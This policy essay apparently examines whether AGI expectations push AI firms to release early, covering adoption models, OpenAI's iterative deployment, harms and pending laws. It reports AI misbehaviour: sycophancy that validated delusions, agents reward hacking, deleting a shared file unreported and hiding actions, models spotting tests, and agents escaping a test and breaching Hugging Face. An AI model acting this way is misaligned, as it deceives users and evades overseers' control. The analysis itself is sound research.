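To test whether believing AGI is near causes early release, we would need to compare companies that differ in this belief but have the same amount to gain. Few such companies exist, because the people who say AGI is near mostly run companies that profit from saying so. If they sound more confident than outsiders, the reason could be self-interest, their knowledge of unreleased models, or both.

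AI executives' interests can also change what they honestly believe. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave participants the same documents from a lawsuit and asked them to predict what the judge would award. Those who knew they would play the plaintiff predicted a larger award than those who knew they would play the defendant. The gap was much smaller when participants learned their roles only after reading the documents. Those who already knew their roles had read the evidence in a way that suited them. An AI executive who has held company shares for years is in a similar position, because they already had a stake in the answer when they read the evidence about AGI.

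Recruitment can have the same effect even if nobody's mind changes. Salvaggio writes that people who work on AGI "pass through a filter that sorts believers from unbelievers", since few would train for a career they thought impossible. Suppose one in five computer scientists expects AGI soon, and those who do are five times as likely as the rest to apply to a company trying to build it. More than half of the company's applicants would then expect AGI soon. Agreement inside AI companies is therefore weaker evidence that AGI is near than it appears.

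This makes it less useful to ask whether leaders' beliefs are sincere or cynical. Leaders will act on a sincere belief even if profit has shaped it. But that belief might fade if profits fell, whereas a belief based on test results would not.

### Experiments that change what managers expect

Randomised experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who receives which information. Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, told randomly chosen German firms about AI's documented productivity gains and about how many firms in their industry used it. This information raised their expectations of AI's potential. A year later, firms were more likely to have adopted AI if the survey respondent had real authority over decisions. This is the best available evidence that expectations about AI cause firms to use it.

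News about rivals can also affect firms' plans to invest in AI. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, studied about 3,300 firms in twelve European Union countries. Half of them learned how many similar firms at home and in the three largest EU economies had invested in AI. These firms then planned to put 10.1% of their investment into AI over the next year, compared with 8.3% for the rest.

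Firms responded to news about domestic firms but not significantly to news about foreign ones, and they responded more strongly in more competitive markets. This suggests they were afraid of falling behind, although they may also have concluded that AI must be useful if firms like them were buying it. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment with about 3,000 Italian firms, found that similar news increased plans to use robots but had no significant effect on plans to use AI.

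Expecting more from AI can make people less willing to adopt it. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed about 2,000 American and British managers one of three short videos. A video about AI replacing workers made managers less willing to adopt AI or argue for it, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. It also made them less willing to hire. A video about productivity had no effect on average, probably because most of the managers were already optimistic. So a manager who becomes convinced that AGI is coming might resist AI rather than rush to adopt it. However, the study measured intentions just after the videos, and bosses may overrule some of these managers.

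None of these experiments changed when people expected AGI. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closest in March 2024, when they gave 2,440 American adults different forecasts for human-level AI, ranging from 2026 to 2060 (ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*). UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that earlier dates made people slightly more worried but didn't significantly change their views on government safety nets. The participants were members of the public who weren't deciding whether to buy or release AI.

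Researchers could run the same experiment with managers without deceiving anyone, because serious forecasts already differ by more than twenty years. They could show half the managers the AI Futures Project's forecast and the other half LEAP's, then compare their firms' purchases and hiring over the next year. This wouldn't work on frontier AI companies, because there are too few of them and their leaders already know these forecasts. For them, the best evidence would be internal records, written before a release, that show both the leaders' private timelines and their estimates of what they would lose by delaying.

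## Does early, wide release help society prepare for AGI?

Some people who expect AGI soon want to release AI early and widely because they think this will make AGI's arrival safer. If they are right, the commercial pressure to release does some good. OpenAI has defended this view since at least 2023, and economists have gone on to model when it holds.

### OpenAI's case for gradual release

In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition to AGI "is better than a sudden one" because it would give people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI also said that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so it preferred to release systems, learn and correct its mistakes rather than plan everything in advance.

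The case for early, wide release depends on whether AGI arrives in one jump or as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that if it arrives in one jump, companies can only practise for it by treating weak systems with far more caution than they seem to need. If progress is gradual, they can make the next system safer by learning from the current one. OpenAI says it used to expect a single jump, which is why it initially withheld GPT-2, and now expects gradual progress.

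Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, disputes this history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argues that OpenAI was already following the gradual approach when it released GPT-2 in stages. If so, a company can release AI gradually without offering each new model to everyone at once.

OpenAI still follows this strategy, which it calls iterative deployment. In April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that society has to "contend with each successive level of AI capability" and that this takes time. He added that iterative deployment wasn't OpenAI's only safety strategy. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) compared AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies built seat belts, traffic laws and crash tests around it. Cars are a favourable example, though, because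 a crash kills a few people and engineers can study it before they design the next model.

In October, Altman responded to Anthropic's call for slower development by saying the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks for the sake of AI's benefits (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*).

OpenAI has also set limits. In its 2023 post, it said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment began to outweigh the benefits, but it didn't explain how it would recognise that point. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promised that OpenAI would slow or stop deploying systems it couldn't sufficiently safeguard. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for smarter AI but also for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *Sam Altman Says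 He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) reported that Altman said these limits could rise as people became more capable and more confident in safety measures.

### AI as a defence against other AI

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wants much smarter models soon so that they can secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection. He also warns that the need for defence must not "become an excuse for recklessness".

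In August 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, applied this reasoning to computer security in *The Defender's Window*. He points out that every company's software contains old, undiscovered flaws. A capable model can find them, so defenders who get the model first can repair the flaws before attackers use them. OpenAI had therefore released its models' hacking abilities only to trusted defenders. But other companies then released models that anyone could download, with similar abilities and only a few months behind, so the defenders' window is just those few months.

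Brockman tried this on his own website with a publicly available model. The model found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. Many of them probably weren't dangerous by themselves. A hospital has far more software than a personal website, and its staff can't let an AI agent rebuild that software in an afternoon.

The speed of repair matters as much as the length of the window. If defenders repair 20% of the remaining flaws each month and attackers get an equally good model after four months, 41% of the flaws will be left by then. Doubling the window to eight months would leave 17%, while keeping it at four months and doubling the repair rate to 40% would leave 13%.

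This is a reason to give defenders access before everyone else rather than to release a model widely, because defenders get no head start if attackers receive the model on the same day. Wide access to slightly weaker models still helps, because small organisations may never join a programme for trusted defenders. In Fortune's *OpenAI president says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face indicative* (2026), Brockman hoped for a world in which defenders could use ten times as much compute as attackers.

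The defence argument is weaker when the danger is losing control of AI. A model that protects a power grid needs access to the grid, so the grid's owners have to be able to trust the model. Pachocki asks for "powerful, aligned AI", but he has also warned that alignment is still unsolved. The argument also has no obvious stopping point. If each new model finds flaws that the last one missed, defenders will always need the next model, and attackers will get something similar a few months later.

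### Why a very productive technology may deserve slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the best-known economic argument for going slowly. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. After a disaster, each sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to remove language models even after finding that they harm learning.

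Three quantities describe the risk:

- μ is the current probability that the technology will ever cause a disaster.
- λ is the rate at which the disaster arrives, if there is going to be one.
- η is the probability that a sector can't switch back.

A sector should adopt the new technology when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck with it

The loss from a disaster includes everything the sector could have produced with the old technology, plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the estimated probability of one, while the new technology's lead over the old one grows. Sectors should therefore adopt it gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

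In their example, the chance of a disaster is initially 20%, and a disaster would arrive after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The table gives the best rate of adoption, calculated from their formula, for two speeds of improvement in the new technology.

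| Years since the technology appeared | Sectors using it, if it improves by 2.6% a year | Sectors using it, if it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The technology that improves faster should take about 59 years to reach every sector, and the one that improves more slowly about 43. This is partly because the possible damage grows with the technology. Delay also sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits are far in the future. With the example's 4% discount rate, the present value of permanent damage is about 71 times the first year's damage if the damage grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8%.

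That ranking depends heavily on the discount rate. At 6% instead of 4%, the same formula gives 31 years for the slower technology and 24 for the faster one. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that when a technology improves faster, it is best to adopt it faster in sectors where the damage would be less than the technology's output. Gradual adoption is still best in all these cases, but these results weaken the claim that a better technology should spread more slowly.

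In the model, firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. In one version, a firm counts damage of 4 as 2. By the formula, firms then finish adopting the two technologies after about 30 and 40 years instead of 43 and 59.

These decades aren't a timetable for AGI. The model requires the technology to improve more slowly than the discount rate, which rules out the explosive growth many people expect from AGI. It also assumes society learns about the danger as time passes, no matter how few people use the technology.

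### When only use reveals the harm

The economist Joshua Gans changes that last assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, society discovers a harm only if people use the AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely. The model has two periods, so society can respond in the second to what it learned in the first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system brings society a benefit of 1 per period and has a 35% chance of also doing harm of 3 per period. Releasing it to everyone always reveals whether it is harmful, and releasing it to half the population reveals a harm half the time. A third option is to spend the first period on laboratory tests, which detect half of all harmful systems, and then release the system if they find nothing. The table gives the expected value of each option over two periods.

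| First period | Society can withdraw the AI | Society can't withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Release to half | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Test in the laboratory | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Releasing the AI to everyone loses 0.05 on average in the first period, but society then knows whether the AI is harmful. There is a 65% chance that it is safe and society can keep a technology worth 1. To do as well, the laboratory would have to catch about 93% of harmful systems. If society can't withdraw the AI after release, the laboratory has to catch only about 21% of harmful systems to do better than a release to half the population.

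So Gans's argument for speed depends on whether society can withdraw the AI, how good the tests are, and how large the harm is. If the harm were 30 per period instead of 3, releasing the AI to everyone would be worth −8.85 even if society could withdraw it afterwards, because one period of harm would already be too much. Gans wrote mainly about job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, where society can usually survive a mistake and correct it.

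A small release may teach nearly as much as a large one. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a test on a limited group of users, after which a regulator decides whether to allow a wider release. The chance of learning about the risks is

(users in the test / users needed to be certain)^α

where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1, a test with 1% of the users needed for certainty has a 63% chance of success. If α is 0.9, the chance is under 2%. Nobody knows the right value for AI, and it surely varies from one harm to another.

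Guerreiro and colleagues quote Altman as saying in 2025 that the only way to address AI's risks was "to ship product and learn". Their own example of learning through use, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, is much more cautious. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) also recommended small experiments over a pause because they can reveal harms while it is still possible to limit the damage.

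Some harms appear only after many people have used a technology for a long time. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model learning from both wider use and the passage of time. They find that society gets the best worst-case guarantee from a limit on how fast a technology can expand, revised as evidence comes in. Expanding slowly preserves the option of stopping if bad news arrives later. A company that replaces its AI model every few months may never learn how years of using the old one would have affected people.

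### What users found and what testers found

Through wide release, OpenAI has found at least one fault that its tests had missed. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests and in a small user trial, though some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. The company began to withdraw it three days after release.

Gans expects laboratories to miss harms that depend on how people respond to AI. A test can show that a model writes good essays, for instance, but not whether students lose the motivation to write their own.

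The most alarming discoveries of 2026, however, came from OpenAI's own testing, which produced the break-in at Hugging Face and the results that led the company to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Brockman wrote that the break-in showed OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do to real computer systems. The company had been releasing models to the public for years by then, but ordinary use was unlikely to reveal this danger because the public versions had safeguards.

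Wide release is most useful for learning how millions of people behave when they have AI, but it is a poor way to learn what a model would do without its safeguards, which matters most for the risk of losing control of AI.

### Do the lessons apply to stronger models?

If a bank repairs its software or a school changes its exams in response to one AI model, the work is still useful when the next model arrives. Lessons about how a model behaves are a less reliable guide to later ones, and OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive".

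*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether AI agents break rules to reach a goal. It compares older and newer models from nine product families in the same 40 scenarios. The newer model broke the rules less often in five families and more often in four. The clearest increases were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT. A company's experience with one model evidently doesn't guarantee that its next will behave better.

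Learning from users can even make the next model worse. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) warns that when companies train new models on material that users selected from older ones, the users' choices act as a hidden reward that can work against safety training. Something similar seems to have happened with the flattering version of ChatGPT, since OpenAI thought that training on users' approval had contributed to the flattery.

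Safety depends heavily on how much of the research done on earlier models still applies to later ones. Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models safety research as a stock of knowledge that lowers the danger of later models. In its main scenario, that knowledge has to make the final model 57 times less dangerous to keep the risk below a fixed limit, which means halving the danger almost six times. If only half of the knowledge still applied to the final model, the danger would halve almost three times, falling by a factor of about 7.5. Research on later models may carry over better, but waiting for them leaves people less protected in the meantime.

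### Can a company take a release back?

A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but this is harder once people have come to rely on the model. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update to GPT-4o within days. When it removed GPT-4o itself at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers. Going back would be much harder for a firm that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work than for users attached to a chatbot.

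Developers cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it. OpenAI's 2023 post listed open-sourcing its models as one way to promote the use of AI, which was a reasonable risk with weak models. For models that can break into well-protected systems, the right-hand column of the table based on Gans's model applies, and in that column testing first did better than any release.

### Does release soften the jump or speed it up?

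*Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a copy of OpenAI's 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, also calls short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. The reason given is a smaller "compute overhang", meaning fewer chips that a company could suddenly put to use once it knew how to build AGI. If AGI came early, while chips were still scarce, it would improve more slowly and people would have longer to adapt.

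Selling AI widely works against this, because the revenue pays for more chips. Chips that serve customers aren't idle, but they can still add to the overhang because a company can move them to research. In Gan's scenario, moving all the compute that serves customers to capability research would give researchers 1.9 times as much compute. If research speed grew with the square root of compute, research would go about 38% faster. That wouldn't be an enormous jump by itself, but it would come on top of the chips that years of sales had already paid for.

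Wide release can also make rivals hurry. OpenAI's 2023 post listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment. The public can adapt only to models it has seen. When a company keeps a much stronger model for itself, people may think they are keeping up while the gap between public and private AI grows.

How gradual the transition feels depends on the time between releases as well as the size of each improvement. Less than three months passed between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, too little time for most schools or courts to change anything in response to the first. According to the 2023 post, slowing down might be important to give society time to adapt, even if the technical problems of alignment didn't require it.

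## What harms can follow from deploying AI widely too soon?

A company has released an AI system too soon if waiting would have prevented harm that outweighs the benefits lost by waiting. Nobody can calculate this exactly, since many of the harms are hard to measure and some haven't happened yet. The best-documented harms, those to ordinary users, are only weakly connected to expectations of AGI. The harms that would follow most directly from those expectations, a loss of control over AI and a financial crash, are still mostly predictions.

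### Harm to users

An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 made the model flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about mental health.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score the model's answers in different ways. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. None of its pre-release tests measured flattery. The company also trusted the users in its small trial over its own uneasy testers, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

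OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, it would have harmed 5,000 people.

OpenAI released a version that users seemed to like, as any company selling a chatbot might. Its account doesn't suggest it was hurrying to reach AGI or to beat a rival.

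Florida claims a much closer connection to AGI in the lawsuit it filed against OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, helped mass shooters and made children addicted. It also alleges that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before a Google release in 2024 and cut months of safety testing to one week because Altman was obsessed with reaching AGI first. According to the complaint, Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time.

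These are allegations, and Florida takes many of them from press reports. Even if they are all true, Google's launch would have been enough reason to hurry, regardless of what Altman believed about AGI. It is also unclear whether more testing would have helped. The team that described its work on GPT-4o as "squeezed" was testing for catastrophic risks, and a few more weeks of those tests might have revealed nothing about how the model would talk to a lonely teenager.

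The complaint is more persuasive in arguing that expecting AGI can make present harms look small. It quotes Altman saying in April 2025 that companies learn to build safe AI by deploying it "while the stakes are relatively low". The stakes aren't low for a user in a mental health crisis, who never agreed to help companies learn, though they may well be low compared with those of AGI.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it for longer, and that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT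 sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents. The states want penalties and changes to the product. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

OpenAI replied that "no system can be perfect" but that it had built protections many other AI products lack, including parental controls and break reminders (quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). It told Levy that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity. These figures are relevant to whether ChatGPT is good for teenagers in general, but they don't refute the lawsuits' claims, because the average could be low even if a small number of teenagers talk to it for hours.

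### Why general-purpose AI is hard to test

A general-purpose model is harder to test than a car's brakes because its developer doesn't know what people will use it for, and the uses change after release. OpenAI, for example, admitted that it hadn't made deeply personal advice a primary focus, because it had seen less of that use a year earlier.

Ruling out rare failures also takes a very large number of tests. If a model passes n independent tests without failing, a tester can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence, it takes about 300 tests without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1%, and about 30,000 to rule out one above 1 in 10,000. If the model has 1,000 different uses and success in one is weak evidence about the others, the developer needs about 30 million tests to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 for every use, and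 has to run them again for the next model.

Testers can't send an AI model as many messages as the public will. The security startup Gray Swan runs competitions in which people try to make AI models break their rules. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts over twelve days in November 2026, and that 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If 500 million people each send a chatbot one message a week, they send nearly 90 messages a week for every attempt recorded there, and will run into failures too rare for the testers to have seen.

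Average scores can hide a failure even when it occurs in a trial. For example, a user may give a chatbot a thumbs-up for confirming their delusions.

Models can also behave differently during a test. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. Test results can overstate a model's capability if it looks up the answers, or its safety if it recognises a safety test.

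Testing an AI system is easier for buyers than for developers, because a buyer only has to test its own use. A hospital that wants AI to draft discharge letters can test it on that task with its own records. If the hospital skips this step because it is in a hurry, it has to rely on the developer's general tests, which are a poor substitute.

### Agents with access to accounts and money

A user can decide not to follow a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent acts for the user and may send an email or spend money before anyone notices a mistake. The people who deploy agents most hastily are likely to give them the widest access and check their work least.

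METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and tried to hide something. The list can't show how common such incidents are, because nobody counts the tasks that went well.

Gray Swan measures how often AI agents engage in what researchers call reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that satisfies the scoring but defeats the purpose of the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a file of about 9 gigabytes that another team was still using and didn't report it.

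The table combines rates from the tracker with others reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Company | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
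| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

If even the lowest rate applied to everyday work, someone who gave an agent 100 tasks a month would have a 55% chance each month of at least one case of cheating, though many cases would be trivial. The 25 scenarios can't represent everything people ask of agents, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

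OpenAI and Anthropic are both racing to build AGI, but their models took the seven best places out of 20 in the ranking, which makes it harder to blame the race for agents' bad behavior. The British institute's study also found no relation between how capable a model was and how much it cheated, according to CyberScoop, a news site about computer security. The institute's researchers blamed the techniques companies use in training. When a user challenged them, fewer than half of the models said that breaking the rules had been wrong.

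There is still a plausible indirect link to AGI, because companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning to make agents good enough to do research, and this training can reward shortcuts as readily as honest work. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. OpenAI's low rates suggest that a company can reduce the problem while continuing to compete, if it makes enough effort.

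### Dependence and shared failures

A firm that has replaced staff with AI must accept the system's faults or higher prices until it has hired and trained people again. Expecting AGI makes this worse if it leads an employer to cut staff before there is good evidence that the AI can do their work. Most dependence on AI, though, probably arises because people find it convenient.

People may also lose skills. The Florida Attorney General cites an MIT Media Lab study that recorded the brain activity of people writing essays over several months. Those who used ChatGPT showed weaker connectivity between brain regions, and 83% of them couldn't remember a passage they had just written. The state presents this as evidence of "cognitive atrophy", but people naturally think less about an essay they didn't write, and the study doesn't show that the ChatGPT users had become unable to write one.

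Another danger is that many organisations fail at the same time. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that when essential institutions depend on the same models, failures may be correlated instead of isolated. Suppose 100 hospitals each use an AI system that fails on 1% of days:

| | Hospitals use 100 unrelated systems | Hospitals all use the same system |
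|---|---|---|
| Average number failing per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that 10 or more fail on the same day | less than 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |

The average number of failures is the same whether hospitals share one AI system or use different ones, but a hospital whose system fails can send patients to its neighbours only if their systems still work. A hospital that considers only its own risk has no reason to avoid the system everyone else uses, and may prefer it because it has the longest track record.

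The flattering update is a small example of a shared failure, since one company's mistake reached all its users within two days. According to the states' lawsuits, ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market. Sienicki and Sienicki's paper is conceptual and contains no data. There is little evidence yet on how many hospitals, banks or public agencies rely on the same model for work they couldn't do without it.

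### Loss of control

OpenAI's agents have already escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, so companies can temporarily lose control of a model. It is much less certain that this could lead to a catastrophe. Curi and colleagues describe one way this might happen, taken from an essay by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, in which "self-sovereign" agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. Wide deployment would make this easier because such agents could hide among millions of legitimate ones.

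*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, is the best outside assessment of the present risk. It examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and much less because of their alignment training or the company's safeguards. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

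This review was fairly light. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on much better access to private data, also judged the risk of catastrophe from the July models to be low. But it found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

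If a model is safe mainly because it is weak, a more capable successor will be less safe unless alignment or safeguards also improve. METR's judgement is therefore compatible with that of Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, because METR assessed only one month's models and Hubinger was considering ten years of better ones. If the annual risk doubled every year and totalled 10% over the decade, it would be about 1 in 10,000 in the first year and about 5% in the last. Neither METR nor Hubinger proposed this pattern, but it illustrates why a low risk today is weak evidence that the risk will be low in 2036.

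Nobody can check Hubinger's number. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Companies publish the results of alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. A sceptic can add that extinction would take a chain of failures, and that evidence for one isn't evidence for the rest. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that harm would have to spread widely, people would have to fail to stop it, and they would then have to be unable to recover.

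Loss of control is the harm most clearly linked to expecting AGI soon, because that expectation is a large part of why companies are building such capable models so fast. Its link to wide deployment is weaker. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says a catastrophe caused by misaligned models is less likely to come from customers' use than from the company's internal use.

### If the investment doesn't pay

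AI companies have signed contracts to buy enormous amounts of computing power because they expect AI to become far more valuable. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that progress could slow or stop before 2030, because of data or energy shortages, for example, though it could also speed up. If progress stalled, customers might not spend enough on AI to cover these contracts, and the losses would spread to chipmakers, data centre builders and the investors who financed them.

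AGI could also arrive on time and still disappoint investors, if several companies sold it at close to cost.

If AI shares fell, many people who never chose to invest in AI would lose money, including through their pension funds. The Florida Attorney General says that AI accounts for more than a third of the value of the American stock market, so a 30% fall in AI shares would take more than 10% off the whole market.

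This hasn't happened, so the evidence consists of the size of the investments and the uncertainty about their returns. The connection with AGI is strong because few people would invest this much in ordinary office software. Wider deployment would reduce this risk if it brought in enough revenue. But a company struggling to meet its commitments has more reason to release a model before it is ready, so financial trouble could make the other harms more likely.

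### The cost of waiting

Delay also does harm, though its victims are harder to identify. A person harmed by a chatbot can sue, but nobody knows which patients would have lived if a hospital had adopted a good diagnostic system three months earlier. If such a system would prevent ten deaths a month, delaying it for three months of testing would result in 30 preventable deaths, so the testing is worthwhile only if it is expected to save more than 30 lives.

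When a newer model behaves better than the one it would replace, holding it back for more tests leaves people using the worse one. In Gray Swan's results, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and the newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. If those rates held in practice, a firm that gave its agents 1,000 tasks a day would have about 548 fewer cases of cheating a day with the newer model. Newer models don't always behave better, and some of this difference may come from the models' size, since Google's Flash models are its smaller and cheaper ones.

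Governments face a similar choice when they regulate AI. Bengio and colleagues call it an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. They also note that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust in AI and slow its adoption. For example, if a hospital rushes a bad system into use, its doctors may be unwilling to try a good one later.

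## Which laws could reduce the pressure to deploy too soon?

A company that wants to test a model properly may still skip the tests if they would make it fall behind its rivals. A law can change that decision by making rivals test too, by making the company pay for the harm it causes, or by reducing what it gains from finishing first. Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and by 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious federal proposals, none of which is law: the MONITOR Act, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act.

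### Approval before release

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require companies to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. His reasons have a lot to do with how soon AGI might arrive. In September, Schiff (2026) asked in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* whether Congress was asleep "as we hurtle towards AGI and the unknown".

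The effect on a race is easy to see in an earlier example, where AGI was two years away and a company had an even chance of winning a prize worth 200 units. It could expect 111.6 units if it released its product at once, but only 103.7 if it tested for six months and its chance of winning fell to 45%. If the law makes its rival test for six months as well, its chance stays at 50%, and testing first is worth

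0.96 × (18 + 100) = 113.3

Both companies now do better by testing than they did when both rushed.

Requiring approval before release does much less to slow development. Whoever finishes first can still apply first, so if every review takes the same amount of time, the leader keeps its lead. A company can also use its new model for research while it waits for permission to sell it. If the biggest advantage comes from recursive self-improvement, a rule that covers only release doesn't reduce that advantage.

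A release rule's effect also depends on the agency that enforces it. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework with such a rule, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, would run. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the framework would bind companies only as far as CAISI has the capacity to enforce it. Suppose five companies each submit six models a year and each review takes 60 days. CAISI would need to run about five reviews at a time. With staff for only two, it could finish about 12 of the 30 each year, and it would soon be under pressure to approve the rest without proper review.

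Other bills would let the government act after release. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes one from Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Such an order could limit the damage from a bad release, but the bill would do little to discourage one, because the company would keep its customers and revenue until the order came.

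### Testing, disclosure and incident reports

The laws already in force mostly require companies to explain what they are doing. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the three state laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| Law | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Signed in September 2025, in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
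| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted by October 2026 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

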